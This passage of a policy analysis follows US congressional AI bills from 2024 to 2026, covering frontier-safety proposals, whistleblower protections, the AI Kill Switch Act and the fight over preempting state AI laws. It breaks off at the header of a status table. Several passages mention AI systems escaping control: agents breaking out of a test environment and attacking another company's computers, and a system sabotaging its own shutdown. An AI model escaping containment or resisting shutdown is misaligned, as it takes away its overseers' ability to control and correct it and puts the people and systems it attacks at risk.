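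Supporters of self-regulation could point to OpenAI, which had announced the day before the lunch that it was canceling the release of a new model because internal tests showed the model did not meet safety standards. No statute required this costly decision. It is weaker evidence of what a company would do if its rivals were ahead and it needed the revenue, or if its own tests failed to detect the problem.

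The accord also stated that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, similarly favored letting the industry work out its own rules, some of which Congress could then codify. Under that plan, the companies would decide what goes into the first draft, a role Hawley did not want them to have.

### Anthropic's draft bill

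Anthropic went further than the accord. Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic representatives had been showing lawmakers a draft bill, and the company confirmed it. According to a spokesperson quoted in AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the results, submit the models to independent evaluation and maintain a "robust security programme".

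The draft resembles the FRONTIER Act, including its figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but differs in how the government could act.

| | FRONTIER Act (as introduced) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Sources of the danger | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes; loss of control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control |
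| Who can stop a model | Commerce Secretary, with court review afterwards | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Outside checks | Verifiers that the department licenses | Evaluators that register with the department |
| State laws | Bars new obligations in three areas | Overrides certain laws, such as California's |

An evaluator that concludes a model poses an imminent risk would have three days to report this to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a judge in Washington to suspend the model. The FRONTIER Act would instead let the commerce secretary act before a court rules. Requiring a judge's approval would better protect the company from a mistaken or politically motivated order, but the model might remain in use while the case was in court.

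Anthropic had a particular reason to want that protection, because the administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its models in June. Anthropic's draft would bar any other federal department or official from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. The FRONTIER Act also limits officials to one procedure, so the idea did not come only from Anthropic.

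Labs could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, so the evaluators would be tempted to be lenient, much as the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would be.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier labs had done, but he considered it "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The table shows that it is weaker in the range of dangers it covers and in how quickly the government could act. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". If its draft is weaker than a bill already before the House, states such as California could argue that this condition has not been met.

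### No markup after the election

When the Senate returned on 9 November, Democrats were due to control its committees from January, so Klobuchar had less reason to accept terms that Cantwell disliked. In its 18 November client briefing, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected that any AI action in the lame-duck session might come on chip exports. Lau and colleagues reported that Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill.

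By late November, Cruz was describing bipartisan conversations about the following year. As of 4 December 2026, there is no sign that the Commerce Committee has marked up a frontier AI bill in the lame-duck session, or that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar have introduced theirs. If Cruz's committee does not act before the term ends on 3 January, the talks will have to continue under a Democratic chair.

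Senate Democrats had not settled how to handle the subject either. Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI, an idea Cruz said "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who is due to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see details first. Democrats reelected Schumer as their leader on 1 December, and his spokeswoman said he was working with incoming chairs on an "ambitious AI agenda" for January.

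## Narrower and stricter AI bills, and AI bills that did get a vote

The Senate talks stalled over how much to require of AI companies and how much to leave to the states. Other bills required less, or addressed harms that hardly anyone disputes. If frontier bills failed because they were too ambitious, these other bills should have got further.

### Protection for whistleblowers

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The law gave him little protection, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and building a dangerous model may be legal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees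 of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the same complaint in an open letter.

Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025. Republicans Hawley and Blackburn joined him, as did Democrats Klobuchar, Schatz and Chris Coons of Delaware. Grassley was particularly interested in OpenAI. His office obtained a 2024 letter in which whistleblowers accused the company of requiring staff to get its approval before disclosing anything to federal officials, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. OpenAI says it has since corrected its agreements.

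Under the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an employer could not punish current or former workers, including contractors, for reporting either of two things:

- A security failure that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.
- An "AI violation", which means a breach of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

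The bill's protection for reporting dangers fills the gap that the employees complained of, because the danger does not have to involve anything illegal. But the bill protects only reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or someone with authority inside the company. Kokotajlo wanted to be free to warn the public, and the bill would not protect a newspaper interview or a post on social media. One reason for the limit is that publishing a model's weaknesses can help criminals exploit them, but it would leave employees unprotected if they went public after officials ignored their warnings.

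Suppose an engineer tells her manager on 1 March that a group of AI agents can break out of its test environment, and the company fires her two weeks later. She files a complaint with the Labor Department on 1 April. If the department had not decided the case by 28 September, 180 days later, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The company could not require her by contract to waive these rights or go to arbitration first.

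A fired whistleblower's hardest task would be to prove why the company fired her. Sayidali and colleagues cite an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. The bill takes its burden of proof from a law that protects airline workers. An employee has to show only that her report contributed to the decision, and the employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. This is sensible because the company holds most of the records.

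The bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, not Grassley's own committee. In support of the bill, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Obernolte's House version, cosponsored by Lieu, went to the Education and Workforce Committee in May 2025 and had not had a markup by 26 November 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported.

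The bill would require less of developers than most AI bills, since they would not have to test a model, publish anything or wait for permission. Grassley, a committee chair, sponsored it, and equal numbers from each party backed it. It probably failed to get a vote because of jurisdiction rather than excessive ambition. Grassley could have scheduled a markup himself if the bill had gone to the committee he chairs.

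### Disclosure, shutdown and a ban

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would also have required little of developers. Don Beyer of Virginia and Anna Eshoo of California, both Democrats, introduced it in the House in December 2023. It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to write rules on what developers of widely used general-purpose models must disclose about their training data and their models' limits. The sponsors were concerned mostly with copyright and with biased or inaccurate answers, so the bill would have done little about nerve agents or escaped AI agents. It never left the Energy and Commerce Committee and lapsed in January 2025. Both sponsors belonged to the House minority, which would have made a markup unlikely even for a popular idea.

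Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, in response to the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems, under rules that the Department of Homeland Security would issue within 90 days.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, not the government, would carry out any order, and that the order would have to be proportionate to the danger. If a model began attacking other companies' computers, the department might first tell its developer to disable the model's ability to run code, and order a full shutdown only if that failed. The developer might also have to move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version, which would matter to a hospital that uses it to schedule operations.

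The FRONTIER Act has an emergency power of its own, and the two bills would use different departments and different triggers.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| What allows it | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred, such as a system sabotaging its own shutdown |
| Harm that counts | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage; some losses of control count without any harm |
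| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | 15 days |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

The Kill Switch Act would cover a system only if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and if its operator had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The revenue test might exempt a model released in July 2027 for its first months on sale, because it would have earned nothing in 2026, unless officials counted older versions as the same system. The cost test would also weaken as computing got cheaper. If prices fell by a quarter, a training run that costs $120 million today would cost $90 million, and the law would no longer cover a model trained that way, even though it would be no safer.

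The bill probably would not have applied to the attack that prompted it. It covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Lieu could argue that the test ended when the agents broke into another company. But the bill also covers only systems that companies offer to others, and the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

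On 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Earlier that month, Lieu told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass it in the lame-duck session. On 18 November, House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest leadership post, so he will be in a much better position to seek a vote starting in January.

A milder response to the attack came from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Their Stop Rogue AI Act, which they announced on 9 September, would have NIST develop guidelines for tracking AI agents and verifying who built them. They had not formally introduced it by the middle of that month, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

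The strictest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled on 23 September 2026. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, the bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most tasks, or that could plan humanity's destruction or loss of power. It would also ban models that try to deceive people, and the ban might cover models that some developers already sold. Executives who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would pause work on the most powerful systems until a new Cabinet department had staff and safety rules, and would then require federal approval for each release of an advanced model. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it had little chance in a Republican Congress whose Speaker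 opposed a moratorium.

### Chatbots and deepfakes

Senators have united more easily over harm to children than over catastrophic risk. The sponsors of the GUARD Act narrowed it before the Judiciary Committee approved it in April 2026. According to Newsmax, an amendment limited the age checks to companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or therapy, rather than AI systems generally. The amendment also dropped a requirement that chatbots remind users every 30 minutes that they are not human. The original text would have made it a crime to offer a chatbot that might have sexual conversations with minors. The amendment softened that provision but raised the maximum fine to $250,000 per offense. The committee approved the bill 22–0 while parents of children who had died or harmed themselves after long chatbot use were in the room.

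Some senators who joined the unanimous yes vote had reservations. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, worried about the security of the identity documents that age checks would collect. Cruz thought the bill still needed work. That week, he and other senators from both parties had introduced a rival bill, the CHATBOT Act. His Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act by voice vote in August, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

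The GUARD Act would bar a 15-year-old from using a companion chatbot even if her parents approved. The CHATBOT Act would let her open an account with a parent's consent, and would require the company to make reasonable efforts to stop the chatbot from encouraging suicide. To hold a floor vote, leaders would have to choose between a ban and parental control, or persuade the sponsors to merge their bills. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a House version of the GUARD Act on the day of the committee vote. There is no sign that the act had reached a floor vote by 4 December 2026.

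Even a very large majority does not guarantee a bill a floor vote. The Kids Online Safety Act, which mainly covers social media, passed the Senate 91–3 in the previous Congress. The version that Rand Paul blocked in September 2026 had 75 cosponsors, 15 more than the 60 votes cloture requires, yet its supporters still resorted to unanimous consent. One reason may be that the House had passed its own version in June without the Senate's duty of care, Biometric Update reported, so a Senate vote would not have settled the dispute between the chambers.

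Blackburn's NO FAKES Act covers *deepfakes*, realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the committee approved the bill on 18 June and that it would require platforms to remove any deepfake not licensed by the person it depicts. The bill would also give people a federal property right in their own voice and likeness, so a singer could sue someone who released a song in an AI copy of her voice.

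On 30 September, the day after Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Blackburn asked for unanimous consent and Cruz objected again. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relies on Politico's reporting, says Cruz was concerned about free speech, including satire and the AI images that Trump often shares. Coons, a cosponsor, called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is" because it had been through hearings and a markup.

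When Cruz blocked Hawley's liability bill in 2023, one of his main complaints was that no committee had considered it. He could not make that complaint about the NO FAKES Act, which he had voted for in committee that summer. Senators sometimes vote to advance a bill while expecting changes before it reaches the floor, as Cruz did with the GUARD Act, so his two positions are compatible. He and Blackburn had also been at odds since a deal on state AI laws collapsed in 2025, and he had told Trump that a larger package containing Blackburn's bill could not pass the Senate.

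### The bills that reached the floor

In the same exchange, Cruz pointed to his own TAKE IT DOWN Act as the only major AI bill this Congress had passed into law. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated. Websites that host users' posts must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. Some digital rights groups warned that the short deadline would lead sites to delete lawful material without checking it.

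Cruz and Klobuchar had first proposed the bill in 2024. The Commerce Committee approved it on 31 July that year, at the same markup as the Thune–Klobuchar bill and the Future of AI Innovation Act. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in December, but the House did not, and the bill lapsed with the others. The sponsors reintroduced it, and the Senate passed it again by unanimous consent on 13 February 2025. The House passed it 409–2 on 28 April, and Trump signed it on 19 May.

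The Take It Down Act had several advantages over the other two bills. Its victims were easy to identify, and included teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them. Its lead sponsor was Cruz, who had objected to other senators' AI bills and became chair of the Commerce Committee in January 2025. Melania Trump campaigned for it at the Capitol, and the president asked Congress to pass it in his speech that March.

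The TAKE IT DOWN Act created new crimes and a strict deadline, while the Future of AI Innovation Act, which failed, only invited companies to submit their models for testing. But the TAKE IT DOWN Act's duties fall on people who post images and the sites that host them, and it does not tell AI developers how to build or test a model. Senators could support it without deciding whether frontier AI was dangerous or which level of government should regulate it.

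The Ratepayer Protection Act reached the floor for a different reason. Data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, use so much electricity that utilities often have to build new power lines and plants for them. If a utility spends $300 million to connect one data center and spreads the cost over a million customers, each of them pays $300. The bill, from Colorado Republican Gabe Evans, would require state utility regulators to consider charging the data center's owner instead, but they could reject the idea.

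The House passed the data center bill 417–3 in September 2026. Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, tried to get it through the Senate by unanimous consent that month. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, proposed passing his own bill instead, and Ohio's other senator objected to that. Republican leaders then brought the House bill to the floor on 30 September. The vote to advance it was 57–43, three short of the 60 needed, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. Four Democrats, including Klobuchar, voted with the Republicans.

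Schumer said the bill was "totally optional" and that Democrats wanted a mandatory one. Evans replied that the House vote had proved the issue was not partisan. Nearly every House Democrat had voted for the same text, which supports his claim, but a senator who hoped for a stronger law had some reason to reject a weak one that might replace it.

The election was a major reason for the timing. Husted and Evans both faced difficult races, voters increasingly opposed new data centers, and Husted's past support for them had become a liability in Ohio. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reports that the bill had no Senate hearings and that Democrats had already signaled they would oppose it. Republican leaders still gave it floor time because a failed vote would put Democrats on record against it weeks before the midterms. The frontier bills offered no such advantage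 because Republicans were divided over them.

The House has also passed bills to help small businesses use AI, including the AI for Main Street Act, the AI-WISE Act and the Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act. The last would have NIST develop guidance on how small firms can use AI, covering matters such as privacy and cybersecurity. Legis1's *AI on Capitol Hill* credits that bill's progress partly to Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee and championed it.

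These bills reached the floor because almost nobody had a reason to oppose them. They offer help without making developers liable or requiring audits, and companies can legally ignore the guidance. Even so, Congress does not always find time for such bills. The research and training bills from Obernolte and Trahan's package were still waiting for a House vote in September.

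## Votes to protect state AI laws

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to stop states from regulating AI. The vote had unusual causes, and the margin overstates how much senators agreed. The Senate never voted on a federal rule for frontier developers.

### A ten-year ban inside a tax bill

The moratorium began in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which added a ten-year ban on most state and local AI regulation to the Republicans' tax and spending package, according to Courier Newsroom. The House passed the package in May 2025 without a separate vote on the ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had not known about the ban when she voted for the package.

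Senate Republicans were using *budget reconciliation*, which lets the Senate pass a tax and spending bill by simple majority, with no filibuster. The "Byrd rule" keeps policy changes unrelated to the budget out of such bills, as CFO Dive explains. A plain ban on state AI laws would hardly affect federal spending, so Cruz, whose committee wrote the Senate version, made the ban a condition of receiving federal money. He first proposed that states regulating AI lose access to a $42 billion broadband fund. On 21 June, the Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on its rules, found that his provision complied with the Byrd rule.

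Cruz then weakened the proposed ban. The revised text would only have barred states that regulate AI from a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). If officials had split each fund equally among the 50 states, a state that kept its AI laws would have given up about $840 million under the first version and about $10 million under the second, a loss California could easily have afforded. By the time of the vote, the ban was closer to a condition on a modest grant, although Axios (2025) reports that some Republicans still objected to putting popular internet grants at risk.

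On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn announced a compromise with Cruz. According to Insurance Journal's *Senate Debates Whether to Adopt Revised State AI Regulation Ban* (2025), it cut the moratorium to five years and let states adopt rules on children's online safety and on artists' images and likenesses. The exception for artists mattered in Tennessee, Blackburn's state, because of Nashville's music industry. In *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025), Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, also lists exceptions for workers and identity theft but calls them "supposed" exceptions.

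The compromise lasted about a day. Cantwell called it "just another giveaway to tech companies" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. The Writers Guild of America East told its supporters to call their senators and demand that they remove the whole moratorium. Late on Monday, Blackburn abandoned her own deal, calling it "unacceptable" because it did less than the Kids Online Safety Act to let states protect children (News From The States). She then offered an amendment with Cantwell, Maine Republican Susan Collins and Massachusetts Democrat Ed Markey to delete the whole provision, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The Senate adopted it shortly after 4 a.m. on Tuesday.

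### Why the Senate voted at all

Under the Senate's ordinary rules, Thune could have kept Blackburn's amendment from reaching a vote, as majority leaders often do. He could not do so under reconciliation, because senators can keep offering amendments after the limited debate time runs out, and the Senate must deal with each one. This session, known as a *vote-a-rama*, lasted 27 hours, according to Inside Privacy. In the Congressional Record for 30 June, Schumer promised "one amendment after the other" to put Republicans on the record, and Thune accepted that Democrats would get the chance to offer all of their amendments.

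Blackburn therefore needed only a simple majority and did not need unanimous consent or the support of a committee chair or leader. The moratorium's opponents also had to act, because it was already in a bill that was about to pass and would have become law if nobody had moved to delete it.

A bare majority could delete an AI policy from the package, but the same procedure would have given little help to a frontier bill. If a senator had proposed mandatory testing of frontier models during the vote-a-rama, any opponent could have objected that the amendment was not germane to a budget bill, and waiving that objection takes 60 votes.

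Republican leaders also had good reason not to defend the moratorium, because they wanted to finish the bill by 4 July and had almost no votes to spare. The Senate passed the bill 51–50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. Three of the 53 Republicans voted against it, and a fourth would have defeated it. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that deleting the moratorium removed a major obstacle for conservatives who were uncomfortable voting for the bill. The House then accepted the Senate's text, 218–214, and Trump signed it.

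### Who the 99 were

Thom Tillis, the retiring North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. He later favored letting the industry work out its own rules. All 100 senators voted, so Cruz must have voted to delete his own provision, and Thune and Lummis must have voted with him.

If all 47 Democrats and allied independents supported the amendment, Blackburn and Collins brought the total to 49. News From The States had expected Hawley, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin to oppose the moratorium too, which would make 52, one more than a majority of the full Senate. The other 48 Republicans were probably deciding whether to be on the losing side of an unpopular cause, so their votes are weak evidence of what they wanted. Cruz was promoting preemption again within five months.

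### Senators' reasons

Cantwell gave her reasons in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. She said Congress "can't just run over good state consumer protection laws", and mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. She added that the vote would allow senators to work together on a national AI framework. Her statement is the best evidence for the view that senators wanted AI restrained, because she treats state laws as something to build on. But she also said the framework should "accelerate" American leadership, a goal that fits Cruz's position too.

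Blackburn said that until Congress passed laws like the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy framework, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens", according to The 19th. Her objection leaves room for preemption once federal protections exist. The federal laws she named concern children and personal data, so a frontier testing law would not have satisfied her condition.

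Neither of them mentioned nerve agents, escaped AI agents or the other dangers that the frontier bills address, which is unsurprising because California and New York had not yet enacted their frontier laws. *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, which regretted the result, counts nearly 100 state AI laws that would remain in force and nearly 1,000 more proposed. Most senators were probably thinking of these laws, which cover subjects ranging from deepfakes to hiring software. The vote still mattered for frontier models because it removed a federal penalty that might have discouraged California and New York from finishing their frontier laws.

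Federalism, the principle that states should govern themselves where the Constitution allows it, was another reason to oppose the moratorium, mostly among Republicans. Axios reported that some Republicans thought their own states had valuable AI rules. Critics of the moratorium included the Heritage Foundation, an influential conservative think tank, and RAINN, an organization that works against sexual violence. In a speech about taxes and spending that Monday, Thune said Republicans want to return power to state and local governments because they are "closer to the people". The bill he was defending still contained the moratorium.

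At least some of the opposition went beyond the exceptions Cruz was willing to make in the failed compromise. On paper, the compromise met the objections about children and artists, but Blackburn could not accept it because she thought the exception for children was too weak. Cantwell also wanted to preserve consumer protection laws.

### A second attempt, in the defense bill

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that by November 2025 Republicans were again circulating preemption language. Cruz and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, sought support for adding it to the annual defense bill. Trump publicly backed the idea, and Sacks, then his AI adviser, led the late push. Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted a federal standard that would override state laws. Insurance Journal reported that some versions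 would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards.

Lawmakers on the House and Senate defense committees did not want the provision in their bill. More than 200 state legislators wrote to Congress against it, and two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also opposed it, according to The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian outlet. Greene said that "federalism must be preserved". Adams (2025), writing in the conservative Daily Signal, warned that the language could make many state laws protecting children moot.

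Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the choice of bill, saying, "I don't see the nexus between that issue and the defense bill." That was probably not his only reason, because he also told Raw Story, in *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, that states had a right to protect their citizens when federal protections were absent. Senators who dislike a proposal often start by criticizing the choice of bill, since that argument can win over colleagues who like the proposal.

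On 2 December, Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption but said Republicans were looking for other places to put it. Thune said that the White House wanted something that would work while preserving states' rights, and that "both sides are kind of dug in". MeriTalk reported that the final text, released the following Sunday, left the provision out.

Neither chamber held a floor vote on the provision in this second attempt. The negotiators left it out, as they had left out the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have created a small testing institute, a year earlier. Preemption failed despite support from the president, House and Senate Republican leaders and some of the country's richest companies, which weakens the idea that industry influence alone decides which AI proposals succeed. Because there was no vote, nobody knows how many senators would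 have supported preemption with better terms and in a different bill.

### Trump's executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, four days after the defense bill's text appeared. An executive order tells federal agencies what to do but cannot repeal a state law. Farmer (2026), in *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations*, explains that states could go on enforcing their AI laws unless a court stopped them. The order used three kinds of pressure:

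- *Lawsuits.* The attorney general would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example by arguing that they burden commerce between states or conflict with existing federal rules.
- *Money.* The Commerce Department would identify "onerous" state AI laws, and states that had them could not receive certain leftover broadband funds. Other agencies would consider similar conditions on their own grants.
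- *Agency statements.* The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models change "truthful outputs".

Five months after senators rejected a condition on broadband money, the president, who could not get Congress to pass it, ordered a version that closely resembles it. The match is imperfect because the order covers only laws that officials call onerous. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) puts the leftover funds at about $21 billion, or 42 times the $500 million at stake in Cruz's revised provision.

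The FTC's argument concerns state laws that lead developers to change their models' answers. For example, a state might require an employer to make sure its hiring software does not disadvantage older applicants, and the developer might adjust the model to comply. The administration's theory is that the adjusted answers may be less truthful, and that federal law therefore forbids what the state requires. Commentators call the theory untested, and it assumes that the original answers were accurate. On 1 July 2026, a year after the Senate's vote, the commission voted 2–0 to seek public comment on a statement along these lines, with a law like Colorado's AI Act as an example.

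This kind of pressure can work without a court ruling, as it did in Colorado. The state's 2024 law required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, and was the only state law that the order named. xAI and the Justice Department sued. Before any court ruled, the state replaced the law with one based on notifying the people affected, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Colorado had already postponed the original law and businesses there had been asking for changes.

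Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, including two Republicans, opposed the Federal Communications Commission's efforts to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In Utah, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, four months after the White House attacked his frontier bill. Voters weigh many issues, but opposing the administration on AI evidently did not turn most Republican primary voters against him.

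### The recommendations of March 2026

Only Congress could set a national standard that reliably displaced state laws, so Trump's order also directed his advisers to write a legislative recommendation. They were not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety or on how state governments buy and use AI. The child safety exception addresses Blackburn's main complaint about the moratorium, at least in principle.

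The White House published its recommendations on 20 March 2026 and asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Schruers, the head of CCIA, welcomed their emphasis on American leadership. EPIC called them "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Congress had not enacted the recommendations by late November.

The administration's new approach was more realistic than the moratorium because it offered some kind of federal standard in return for the state laws. But the phrase "minimally burdensome" put off Democrats, who saw little reason to trade state rules for weak federal ones.

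### The next defense bill, and Cruz's SANDBOX Act

The defense bill for the 2027 fiscal year gave supporters of preemption another chance to pass it. There is no sign that they had added it by 4 December 2026, when the text was not yet final. The main technology dispute that Lau and colleagues describe was over chip exports. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI. That exemption would change federal law but would not by itself affect state AI safety rules.

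A fair comparison should also include standalone bills backed by opponents of regulation. The best known is Cruz's SANDBOX Act of September 2025, which would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers of federal rules. Cruz chaired the committee responsible for it, so he could schedule a markup without another senator's permission. His September 2026 remark that the TAKE IT DOWN Act was this Congress's only major AI law implies that the SANDBOX Act had not been enacted. Whether it received a floor vote in either chamber still needs to be checked. If it did not, the lack of votes on AI bills extends to deregulation, and hostility to safety rules cannot fully explain it.

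### Deleting a ban and passing a rule

The table sets the two attempts at preemption beside two proposals for federal action on frontier AI.

| Proposal | Where it stood | What its opponents had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on state AI laws, July 2025 | In a budget bill that was about to pass | Win a simple majority to delete it | Deleted, 99–1 |
| Preemption of state AI laws, December 2025 | Proposed for the defense bill | Persuade negotiators to leave it out | Left out without a vote |
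| Future of AI Innovation Act, December 2024 | Proposed for the defense bill and a year-end package | Persuade negotiators to leave it out | Left out without a vote |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from September 2025 | Separate bill in Cruz's committee | Nothing, unless the committee took it up | No vote by 4 December 2026 |

Of the four measures, only the moratorium came to a vote, and only it would have become law if its opponents had done nothing. Opponents of the other three could win by waiting. Procedure therefore explains most of the contrast between the 99–1 vote for state laws and the absence of votes on federal ones. If Cruz had introduced the moratorium as a separate bill, it would have needed 60 votes for cloture, and Thune would probably not have called it up.

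The vote is some evidence that at least a bare majority of senators, including several Republicans, were unwilling to penalize states for regulating AI when Congress had put nothing in place of their laws. That unwillingness limits what Congress will do for the industry. The vote does not show what a majority would replace those laws with, and senators who agree that states should be free to act can still disagree completely about what the states should do.

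### How state laws complicate federal ones

Support for state laws can also block federal bills. Suppose a state requires developers to publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents, and a federal bill would require only the plans and override the state's reporting rule. A senator from that state who worries about AI has good reason to oppose the bill, because her constituents would be safer without it. A senator from a state with no AI law might support the same bill because it would add some protection there.

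Neither Warner nor Lummis opposed preemption outright. Warner told Raw Story that it "makes sense, but only if you've got strong guardrails". Lummis called herself "normally a states' rights girl" but thought that AI was a matter of interstate commerce and needed a federal baseline. She asked "Where is the level?" and admitted that senators did not agree on how much federal regulation there should be.

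A bill in the 119th Congress had to satisfy at least seven Senate Democrats, Cruz as committee chair, and Trump. Cruz and the White House wanted preemption of state AI laws. Many Democrats would accept it only with strict federal duties, which the White House did not want. The dispute arose in the September talks among Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, and again over the FRONTIER Act, whose preemption clause Trahan had to rewrite. A weaker clause makes a bill easier for Democrats to support but gives companies less reason to accept new duties. A federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in force would not provide the single set of national rules that companies want.

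The election made the exchange less likely. The National Law Review expects congressional preemption to become "far less likely" because Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum. Until January 2029, though, Trump can veto a bill that sets only a minimum, and states would keep writing the rules in the meantime. Each new state law gives companies another reason to want a national standard and that state's members of Congress another reason to oppose a weak one.

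Preemption cannot explain why every bill failed. The AI LEAD Act would let states adopt stronger protections, so defenders of state laws had no reason to oppose it over preemption, yet there is no sign that it had a markup either.

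## What a missing vote can and cannot show

Preemption cannot explain every missing vote, so there must have been other causes. The table gives the status of eleven frontier AI bills as of 4 December 2026. R, D and I mark Republican, Democratic and independent sponsors, with the lead sponsor's party first. The last column shows whether the two sides argued over displacing state laws.

| Bill | Introduced | Tool | Sponsors | Committee | Furthest stage | Where it stopped | Preemption in dispute |
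|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
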